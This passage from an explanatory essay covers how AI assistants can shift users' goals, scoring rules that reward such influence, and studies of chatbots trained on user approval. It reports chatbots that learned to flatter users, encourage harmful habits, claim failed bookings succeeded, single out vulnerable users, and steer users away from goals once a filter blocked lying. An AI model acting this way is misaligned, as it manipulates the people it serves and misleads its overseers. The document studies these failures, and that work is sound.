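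The researchers then checked whether people kept the requirements they had formed, as the simulated users always do. A language model flagged conversations that seemed to contain a reversal, and the researchers reviewed each one by hand. They found genuine reversals in only 4 of the 75 conversations, including a switch from fantasy to realism and another from free verse to rhyme. They could have missed reversals that the language model did not flag, but the low number gives some support to the assumption that people mostly add to their goals.

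The low number of reversals is weak evidence about where the additions came from, because a writer who has been steered successfully would also accept a requirement and keep it. Comparing the goals of people who had the same topic but different assistants would be more informative, but the published comparison covers ratings, time and participants' comments instead.

### How simulated users differ from people

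Even when the goal is fixed, language models simulate people imperfectly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout. They combined measures of conversational behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated users scored 76.0, while different groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

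The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. It also rarely wrote short messages, which made up 29% of people's turns. Simulated customers tended to give more information at once and to complain less when things went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in as many as 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

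A simulated customer can be cooperative without being suggestible. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people, with remarks such as "On second thought, let me try giving you my email instead." These were changes in how to reach a goal, not in the goal itself. None of the index's components measures whether a user ends up wanting something different. The study could hardly have measured that, because the people were also acting out written instructions that assigned their goals.

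The participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, which suggests that people's judgments can differ from the answer key. Some participants may have accepted a reasonable solution that the key didn't allow, and others may have believed an agent that wrongly told them the job was done. Earlier audits had also found errors in the benchmark. The figure combines all of these possibilities with any cases in which the agent persuaded a customer to settle for something else.

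Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 playing the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two agents with different simulated customers could mistake a gap of that size for a difference in the agents' quality.

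Seshadri and colleagues then compared simulated customers with people in four countries, using 18 tasks of varying difficulty. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of them. Part of this second gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, since five failures in a row don't mean the true success rate is zero. The mismatch also varied by group, with an average error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If simulators reproduce ordinary conversation less well for some groups, their designers can't assume one level of suggestibility will suit everyone.

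### What a simulator with open end points would need

An assistant can influence a simulated user's goal only if the user could end up with different goals. The branches in a DiscoverLLM tree don't allow this, because they all describe the same finished work. A designer could instead build several trees from the same opening request, so that "somewhere quiet" might lead to a mountain village, a lakeside cottage or a resort. Accepting some requirements would rule out others. Researchers could then run many copies of the same simulated Dana with different assistants and record which goal each copy ended up with.

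The simulator would also need a model of suggestibility, meaning how likely the user is to adopt a requirement because the assistant proposed it. A crude version would use one number, s, for the chance that the user adopts a suggestion she was not already inclined to accept. DiscoverLLM in effect sets s to 0, and the user who adopts everything has an s of 1. With s at 0.2, a list of 20 such suggestions would add four requirements on average, one more than Dana discovered from the well-chosen guesthouse. A realistic version would let the chance depend on how the assistant presents an option and which alternatives it compares the option with. It would also let Dana reject suggestions, reconsider them and change her mind for her own reasons.

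Parts of such a simulator already exist. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model in which a person's goals can change from one step to the next, partly in response to what the agent does. In its example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients" and adds "don't buy dairy" after the agent asks about other considerations. The model allows for the question having either created that requirement or uncovered it. The paper's grocery experiments are more limited, with simulated shoppers that follow ten written profiles. The agent's reward in the model is the number of current goals it satisfies, so an agent that could add goals might benefit from adding easy ones.

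Simulators built for recommender systems, which suggest products or films, offer another starting point. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) surveys these simulators and proposes judging them partly on whether a designer can control how a user's interests drift, and on whether they match people's causal responses, meaning how people's behaviour changes because of what the system shows them. A model of suggestibility has to get these responses right. Other researchers have built simulated users that an assistant can manipulate, to test whether training teaches the assistant to manipulate them.

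The hardest part is choosing realistic values, and asking a language model to act more like a person does not reliably produce them. In a small trial, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a prompt based on their own findings about human customers. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Human data can help. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) draws simulated users' preferences from a model trained on people's ratings, so they start with a realistic range of tastes. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one simulator on messages that real users had sent to chatbots, then trained assistants with different simulators and tested the assistants with 283 people. The assistant trained with a role-playing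 language model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is about chance level. The one trained with the simulator built from real messages won 58%. In a separate automated test, that assistant's advantage was largest on open-ended work such as creative writing.

Ordinary chat records are not enough to measure how suggestible users are. Suh and colleagues gave each simulated user an intent that a language model had summarised from a real conversation. If the original chatbot had talked someone into a resort, the simulated user could bring the goal "plan a resort holiday" to the next assistant, with no record that the first chatbot had influenced it. The records also contain only one version of each conversation, so researchers can't tell from them what the same person would have wanted after hearing different suggestions.

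Calibrating the simulator would require an experiment. Researchers could recruit people with similar vague requests, ask what they wanted at the start, and randomly vary which options they heard about, in what order, and with what reasons. Differences between the groups' final goals would show how strongly suggestions affect people on average. The researchers could then fit the simulator to some of the conversations and test its predictions on the rest, which would preferably involve different people and tasks.

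## Why scoring against the user's final goal can reward influence

When a conversation can lead a user to different goals, an evaluator has to choose which one to score the assistant against. Hypothetical numbers for Dana's two assistants show how much this choice matters.

Suppose an evaluator scores a plan from 0 to 1 by the share of a goal's requirements it meets, with more important requirements counting for more. One assistant has led Dana to want a mountain village with cool nights and a small guesthouse. It has planned a trip to one, but the bus runs only twice a day and the guesthouse is full for two nights. The other assistant has led her to want a resort with a pool, a spa and no cooking, and has booked one that offers nearly all of that. The evaluator can score either plan against either goal, or against her opening request for a week "somewhere quiet".

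| Standard | Village plan | Resort plan |
|---|---|---|
| Village goal | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Resort goal | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Opening request | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Final-goal scoring judges the whole interaction by the goal the user holds at its end. The village assistant gets 0.7, because Dana ends up wanting a village, and the resort assistant gets 0.9, because she ends up wanting a resort. The resort assistant scores higher, but this may only be because its requirements were easier to meet. Asking Dana which plan is better won't help, because her answer depends on which goal she holds. She prefers the village plan by 0.7 to 0.3 if she wants a village, and the resort plan by 0.9 to 0.2 if she wants a resort.

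Initial-goal scoring scores the interaction against the user's goal at the start. This reverses the ranking, with the village plan scoring 0.8 and the resort plan 0.5. However, it leaves out most of what Dana came to want. Cool nights add nothing to the score, even if she had always slept badly in the heat, so an assistant gets no credit for helping her realise this. A week in a quiet suburb might score as well as a week in the village.

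Suppose a single assistant could lead Dana to either goal, and that without its influence she would settle on a village 60% of the time and a resort 40% of the time. If the assistant leaves those odds unchanged and serves whichever goal she forms, its average final-goal score is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78. If it always leads her to the resort, it scores 0.9. If each plan instead scored 0.8 under its own goal, the assistant would gain nothing by changing the odds.

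### A model in which goals can change

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, which changes the state and earns a reward. The function that sets the reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues relax that assumption in what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

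- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as which rooms are free and what the assistant has booked.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates the agent's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- T gives the probability of each next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action. An action can therefore change the booking, Dana, or both.
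- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. There is one such function for each θ.

The interaction has a horizon of H steps. Dana's goal at a given moment corresponds to the reward function for her cognitive state θ at that moment, although θ covers more than goals. If news of building work lowers her ratings of coastal plans, her reward function may change in the model even though she still wants quiet. Carroll and colleagues think it reasonable to separate such changes of belief from preferences, but doubt that anyone can do so fully.

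Carroll and colleagues argue that someone must decide which of Dana's goals to judge each step by, even if her goal is treated as one more fact about the world and given as an input to a single reward function. Using whatever goal she holds at the time is already one such decision. They also prove that once someone has made the decision, an ordinary Markov decision process can reproduce it, provided the state records the history of the interaction.

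A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with R_θ. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Dana's case is normatively ambiguous because the village plan scores higher under one of her possible goals and the resort scores higher under another.

Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the agent does nothing at every step, and use it as the baseline for influence. Let ξ^θ = (θ_0, …, θ_{H−1}) be the sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. The "natural reward evolution" is P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the probability of each such sequence if the agent does nothing. A policy π influences the person if P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop). A scoring rule creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under the rule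 influences the person.

Dana's natural odds were 60% for a village and 40% for a resort. An assistant could get the best final-goal score only by making the resort certain, so it had an incentive to influence Dana's goal. When each plan scored 0.8 under its own goal, the assistant could get the top score without changing the odds, so it had no such incentive.

An influence incentive need not be harmful, and the agent need not be trying to change the user's goal. If the only way to plan a good trip is to ask Dana how she sleeps, every best-scoring assistant will ask, and her goal may change as a result. Carroll and colleagues also include accidental side effects. In their example, a rule rewards an agent purely for acting at random. If random behaviour happens to change people's preferences, that rule creates an influence incentive, even though it doesn't refer to preferences.

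### Which moment's goal should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, five of which try to limit influence or to single out better preferences. The other three simply use the goal from a different moment. If R_θ is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and each sum runs over the steps t = 0 to H − 1, the rules are:

- Real-time reward: U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}. The goal the person holds at each step judges that step.
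- Final reward: U_FR = Σ R_{θ_H}. The goal she holds at the end judges every step.
- Initial reward: U_IR = Σ R_{θ_0}. The goal she held at the start judges every step.

Final reward and initial reward are formal versions of final-goal and initial-goal scoring.

A recommender system that learns from clicks comes close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. So does a chatbot trained on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply. If the user instead rates the whole conversation when it ends, the training signal is closer to final reward.

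Carroll and colleagues also compare final reward to standard training on human feedback, because a reply may have already swayed annotators through flattery, an authoritative tone or omissions by the time they judge it. Initial reward resembles a two-stage method in which developers first learn what a user wants, then train an assistant against that fixed record in long simulated conversations. Scoring against the goals planted in many simulated users is similar, except that those users can't change.

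These comparisons are loose, partly because they depend on what counts as a step. Training on human feedback resembles final reward if each step is a single token, but it resembles a rule that looks only one step ahead if each step is a whole reply. The comparisons also work best when the person giving feedback is the one whose goal may change, and paid annotators often judge conversations they took no part in. Kanwal and Tran draw the broader lesson from this work that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

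### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob, or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

Before Bob is convinced by conspiracy theories, he assigns a reward of 10 to the system doing nothing and −100 to it showing him the theories. He would want the system to leave him alone even if he became a conspiracy theorist. Once convinced, he assigns −100 to the system doing nothing and 100 to it showing him more.

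Suppose Bob starts unconvinced and the system uses real-time reward. Showing him the theories loses 100 points at the first step, but he is convinced by the second, so showing them then earns 100. After two steps, always showing the theories has earned 0 points and never showing them has earned 20. After three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Over H steps, they are 100H − 200 and 10H, so converting Bob earns more whenever the horizon is three steps or longer.

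Final reward removes even the initial cost. Bob is convinced by the end, and convinced Bob gives the first step 100 points as well, although he hated it at the time. Converting him therefore pays in a single step, by 100 to 10. The totals over three steps are:

| Scoring rule | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward, if Bob starts unconvinced | 30 | −300 |
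| Initial reward, if Bob starts convinced | −300 | 300 |

Adding up the ratings of two versions of Bob assumes that both use the same scale. Someone who defends real-time reward because a converted Bob spends most of his time pleased with what he sees is making this assumption. A second example from Carroll and colleagues shows why it can be a problem. In one cognitive state, a person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. Influence moves her into another state, where she gives inaction 25 and influence 20. In both states she would rather the system did nothing, which would earn 10 points over two steps. But a system that influences her first and then does nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, so real-time reward favours a policy that she doesn't want in either state.

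If unconvinced Bob could object more strongly when the system has longer to influence him, convinced Bob could raise his own ratings in reply, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

Influence can seem welcome even in a case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge −100 while tired and 100 once she has energy. Her ratings of doing nothing also match Bob's, as do the ways each action changes her. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only these numbers must recommend the same behaviour in both cases.

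### Why the initial goal can also reward influence

Scoring against Bob's initial goal protects him only if he starts out unconvinced. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best-scoring system keeps showing him theories, although he would have returned to his natural state without them. If he recovers by chance, the system converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later what he wants may not help, because if the system has kept him convinced, he will say that he wants more theories. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk for a therapy chatbot trained on what a client wanted at the outset. If the client began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would have an incentive to encourage them, even though the client might otherwise have come to question them.

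An agent scored against the user's initial goal can still have a reason to move the user away from that goal, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he takes up the life of a poet, he will find that he dislikes it.

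The initial reward function rewards being a poet, so the best-scoring policy is to push Derek into poetry and keep him there. This changes his cognitive state to one in which he rates his life at −10 per step, but those ratings don't count toward the score. An assistant that did nothing would have left his ambition intact. Every optimal policy therefore influences him, moving him away from the goal the rule was supposed to protect. With a larger negative number, the result could be arbitrarily bad by Derek's later standards.

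The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart itself, which is a side effect of giving him what he first asked for. Something similar could happen to Dana if the plan that best fits "somewhere quiet" is an isolated hut, and three silent days there leave her wanting company. Scoring against her initial goal would still count the remaining days as a success.

Real-time reward gives the better answer in Derek's case, because the best policy under it is to leave him alone. The best policy under final reward is to push him into poetry at every step except the last, presumably so that when he judges his life at the end, he once again admires the way he has been living.

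Carroll and colleagues also imagine influence without persuasion. In a cooperative cooking game, a person and a robot put onions in pots and carry finished soups to a counter. The person earns a small bonus for doing the job she likes, and doing a job makes her like it more. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, so someone who loves onions can earn three bonus points per soup, while someone who loves plates can earn only one. Under real-time or final reward, a robot working with a plate-lover would have reason to block the plates until she delivered onions and came to enjoy it. Under initial reward, it would have reason to keep her away from the onions in case she came to enjoy them. An assistant that leaves villages out of its list of options can influence Dana in much the same way.

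### When a longer horizon makes influence pay

Converting Bob under real-time reward paid only over three or more steps. Theorem 1, which Carroll and colleagues prove, generalises the pattern to a class of cases that meet the following conditions. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every action has a certain outcome. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ_A at the start and θ_B after influence. She moves from θ_A to θ_B only if the agent takes a particular action in a particular state that it is able to reach, and she can never move back. (Bob can move back, so the theorem doesn't formally cover him.)

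Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average of real-time reward per step when the agent follows policy π from state s and cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) U_RT over the first h steps.

Let s_0 be the starting state, s_B the state immediately after the influence, and Π_A the set of policies that never influence the person. If there is a policy π and a number ε > 0 such that

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max_{π′ ∈ Π_A} r̄(π′, s_0, θ_A) > ε,

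then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the agent can earn more per step on average after influencing the person than it could ever earn without doing so, then over a long enough period every best-scoring policy influences her. The agent pays the cost of influence once, while the gain keeps accumulating.

Dana's numbers fit the theorem if she takes a holiday every year, starts out wanting villages, and permanently prefers resorts after staying at one. An assistant that always books villages earns 0.7 a year. One that always books resorts earns 0.3 the first year, when Dana judges the holiday by her village goal, and 0.9 each year after that. Both have earned 2.1 after three holidays, and after the fourth the resort assistant leads by 3.0 to 2.8. Under final-goal scoring, the resort assistant was ahead within a single conversation.

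Shortening the horizon may not reduce influence, because the horizon's length affects influence in three ways. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent can't learn a ten-step strategy in five-step conversations. It also allows more time for the gains from influence to outweigh the losses, as the theorem describes. But it can also discourage influence, because the score then includes delayed harm.

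Clickbait is an example of delayed harm. A misleading headline gets more engagement now than ordinary news, but leaves the user disillusioned and less engaged later. A recommender that looks only one step ahead therefore chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead recommends ordinary news. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They warn that longer horizons could also make it worthwhile for a system to encourage addictive habits, which take longer to form.

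The effects can combine so that influence is optimal only over a middle range of horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third and one point less at each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the agent can't change the person. With two to five steps it can, but influence scores less than doing nothing. Influence is optimal for horizons of six to fifteen steps, and doing nothing is better again from sixteen onwards.

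A short horizon also makes an assistant less useful. CollabLLM's training rewarded questions that help later, but a rule that scored only the next reply would give them no credit.

Developers may also train for longer horizons than they realise. Suppose a video service chooses each recommendation to maximise the predicted length of the user's whole session, then repeatedly retrains its predictions on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the policy a long-horizon planner would choose, even though the service optimises only one recommendation at a time.

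### Earlier versions of the argument

The basic worry is older than this model. According to Carroll and colleagues, their coauthor Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a system trained straightforwardly to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

The same year, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examined when an agent would have reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. An agent could rewrite the code that calculates the reward. Another form of interference is "feedback tampering", which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams, which map what an agent's decisions can affect and what affects its reward. In Dana's case, final-goal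 scoring creates a path from the assistant's suggestions, through her goal, to its score.

The survey describes the proposed remedies as cutting links of this kind. Initial-goal scoring cuts the link through Dana's later goal, but Derek's case shows that influence can remain as a side effect. That is one reason Carroll and colleagues adopted a broader definition, under which an influence incentive exists if the best policies change people by any causal route.

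*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) considers a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and treats keeping the incentive to change users hidden as a design goal.

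*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) applied causal influence diagrams to media recommendation and argued that remedies for similar tampering problems would not work in that setting. In its simulation, a standard learning algorithm learned to shift users' preferences.

Most of this earlier work focused on rules like real-time reward and looked for ways to remove the incentive. Carroll and colleagues then compared the rules and found that even ignoring every later change in a person's preferences does not reliably remove the incentive.

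### From an incentive to behaviour

All these results assume that we know which goals a person could form and how likely each action is to produce them, which nobody knows for a real user. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their main conclusion, because choosing between a person's goals remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. But it weakens any prediction about a particular product, because the incentive to influence the user depends on the exact rewards and probabilities. For example, if convinced Bob gave −100 to everything, converting him would never maximise real-time reward, however long the horizon.

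The examples are also tiny. Each has two or three cognitive states, and the researchers picked the rewards because they seemed plausible. The examples prove that a scoring rule can fail, but they don't show how often it does.

Doing nothing is also hard to define for an assistant. If Dana asked for help and got no reply, she might turn to a search engine, her sister or another assistant, and each could leave her with a different goal. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If Dana's baseline were a rival assistant that promoted resorts, she would probably want a resort anyway, and the village assistant would count as the more influential one.

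Even when an incentive is well defined, training may not find the policies that would score best. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a forum essay about training methods that reinforce actions after they earn reward, distinguishes agents that get a lot of reward from agents that reliably choose reward over completing the task. If the assistant never promotes the resort during training, such a method can't reinforce promoting it. If the assistant occasionally does and scores 0.9, promoting resorts could become a habit, whether or not the assistant represents Dana's goal or its own score. It could also have learned the habit from travel advertising in its training text, without any incentive from the score.

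Good behaviour so far also provides limited reassurance. Krueger and colleagues point out that changing the learning algorithm or the training set-up can expose a previously hidden incentive, so an assistant that left Dana's goal alone under one training method might not under the next.

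## Whether trained systems learn to influence the people who score them

Researchers have mostly used simulated people to test whether systems learn to influence the people who score them when training rewards it. They first tested simple recommenders and later language models. Some developers have also described what happened when they trained models on real users' reactions.

### Early simulations

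The simplest experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* include a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent only on its score in the current round, so it should have learned to defect, and with a standard learning method it nearly always did.

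They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of an agent side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now learned to cooperate. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have a higher score when the copies were compared, so the selection step favoured a long-term strategy that the basic training did not.

The same researchers also built a toy version of their click-predicting recommender, using news articles. In this simulation, showing an article to one type of user always makes that type more interested in its topic, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, but they changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra influence appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. Because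 the researchers built the influence into the simulation, the experiment shows that the choice of learning algorithm can increase it, but doesn't show how easily news changes real readers.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represented each simulated user's taste as a point on a circle. They assumed that people drift toward tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. They also made users with tastes near two points on the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised engagement at the next step, and another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to maximise it over the long run.

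The long-run recommender drew users' tastes toward a single spot and earned more engagement than the next-step recommender, 7.49 against 5.71. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start, the long-run recommender scored lower, −0.08 against 1.99, the same reversal as with Dana's village and resort. The next-step recommender also shifted tastes, though less strongly, so short-term training did not prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that not all real settings will have that property.

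### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

A recommender chooses from a list, while a language model can flatter, reassure, argue or lie. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval would lead a chatbot to do these things. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by current standards and already had safety training. They used four tasks:

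- In the therapy task, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and tends to approve of replies that encourage it.
- In the booking task, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error.
- In the advice task, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In the politics task, a user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

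In each round of training, the chatbot answered a new sample of users played by a second language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely. They repeated the process with the adjusted chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

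The researchers did not give the chatbot examples of manipulation to copy, and it behaved well at first in nearly all conversations outside the advice task. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in the therapy task, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of activities users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model, and with another training method that used only the best-rated conversations.

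They then changed the therapy users so that only a few rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background notes for those few implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result also held when the notes did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so the chatbot could use other cues to identify them.

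A developer could easily miss behaviour aimed at so few people. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed little change, even when every user in training was exploitable. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's.

### Which behaviours changed the user's goal

These behaviours all raised the chatbot's ratings, but only some of them could make the user's goal endogenous.

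| Task | What the chatbot learned to do | Effect on the user's goal in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage a harmful habit | None, because the conversation ends after one reply |
| Politics | Agree with the user's opinion | None, for the same reason |
| Booking | Claim that a failed booking succeeded | None, but the user wrongly believes the goal has been met |
| Booking | Suggest that the trip may be a bad idea | The user may give up the trip |
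| Advice | Leave out the risks of a harmful activity | An undecided user becomes more likely to do it |

The false booking is like the undisclosed nightclub next to Dana's resort, since checking the airline's records would expose the lie. In the therapy and politics tasks, the chatbot learned to endorse something the user already felt or believed. Real people might hold an opinion more firmly after a chatbot agrees with it, but the simulation has no later turn in which that could happen.

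In the advice task, the chatbot does affect what the user decides to do. In one opening, a stressed worker wonders whether online bingo is a safe way to relax. After the chatbot replies, another model estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the simulation uses it to draw the outcome at random. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot raised its score partly by learning to get more users to go ahead.

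This result is good evidence that training can find such a strategy, but the designers decided in advance that the harmful choice would please users. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. The setup also differs from Dana's case because the chatbot gains from the user's good mood, whereas Dana's resort assistant gains because her new goal is easier to serve.

The closest match to Dana's assistant is the chatbot that discourages travel. It cannot complete a booking because the tool always fails, but it can satisfy a user who no longer wants one. After a failed attempt it might ask, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The question pushes the user toward a goal that takes no work to meet. However, the researchers counted how often the chatbot tried to put users off, so their results don't show that users stopped wanting to go. The user also arrives with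 a definite request, so the task is much less open-ended than planning a week "somewhere quiet".

Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call what they found "feedback gaming" because the chatbot mostly exploits flaws in how users give ratings. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as changes in preferences or values. They note that the same behaviour could fit either description mathematically.

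### How safety training and filters affected the results

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, which teaches a model to prefer harmless answers. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem had gone away.

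The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best on every task. In the therapy and politics tasks, the judge could identify most of the bad replies, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

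In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. A judge can easily object to a false confirmation, but a question about the weather can look like ordinary care. This is the study's most important result for an evaluator worried about endogenous goals, because the chatbot learned to influence what users wanted. A check for only false or plainly harmful statements may miss that influence.

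When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so an evaluator can't rely on an assistant's own explanation to tell whether it is steering someone.

The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than it did over one or two. That may reflect the limits of their method, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that longer horizons can make influence worthwhile.

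### Whether the simulated users were too easy to manipulate

One can object that the chatbot behaved badly because the researchers built users who reward bad behaviour. The vulnerable therapy users approve of harmful encouragement because their instructions make them. A chatbot trained on people who value hard truths would have learned to behave differently.

Williams and colleagues reply that they set out to show what can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. Their experiments test whether optimisation will find an existing weakness, how quickly it will do so, and whether the resulting behaviour will be visible. The 2% result makes their reply much stronger, because it requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful responses. The reply is weaker for the advice task, where the result depends on users both enjoying the harmful activity and being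 open to persuasion.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether behaviour learned from simulated people works on real ones. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred, then showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from a trained model and one from the same model before training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so at least some of what the model had learned from simulated buyers carried over.

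Training usually made the messages less honest, though dishonesty was often rare to begin with. The share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% in the model that people judged. In the other model's social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. One exception was the first model's posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

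The rise in misrepresentation affected only about one extra pitch in 300, so it probably cannot explain why people preferred the trained pitches. Clearer writing or more persuasive framing may explain most of the advantage, but El and Zou did not separate their effects. Their audiences read single messages and chose between them, so the experiment shows which pitch people preferred but not whether a conversation changed what they wanted to buy.

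### Training on the approval of real users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began a full withdrawal on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes, including some involving memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

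The checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have prevented the mistake, since the ratings favoured the behaviour that OpenAI later judged harmful.

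This episode is evidence that user approval can reward sycophancy outside a simulation. It does not show that the model changed anyone's goals, because OpenAI reported how the model behaved and how users rated it, but not what users wanted before and after their conversations. Urging someone to act on an impulse or validating a doubt could change a goal, but OpenAI's account does not establish how often either happened.

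OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, but it could still reward a lasting change like the one in Alice's eating habits.

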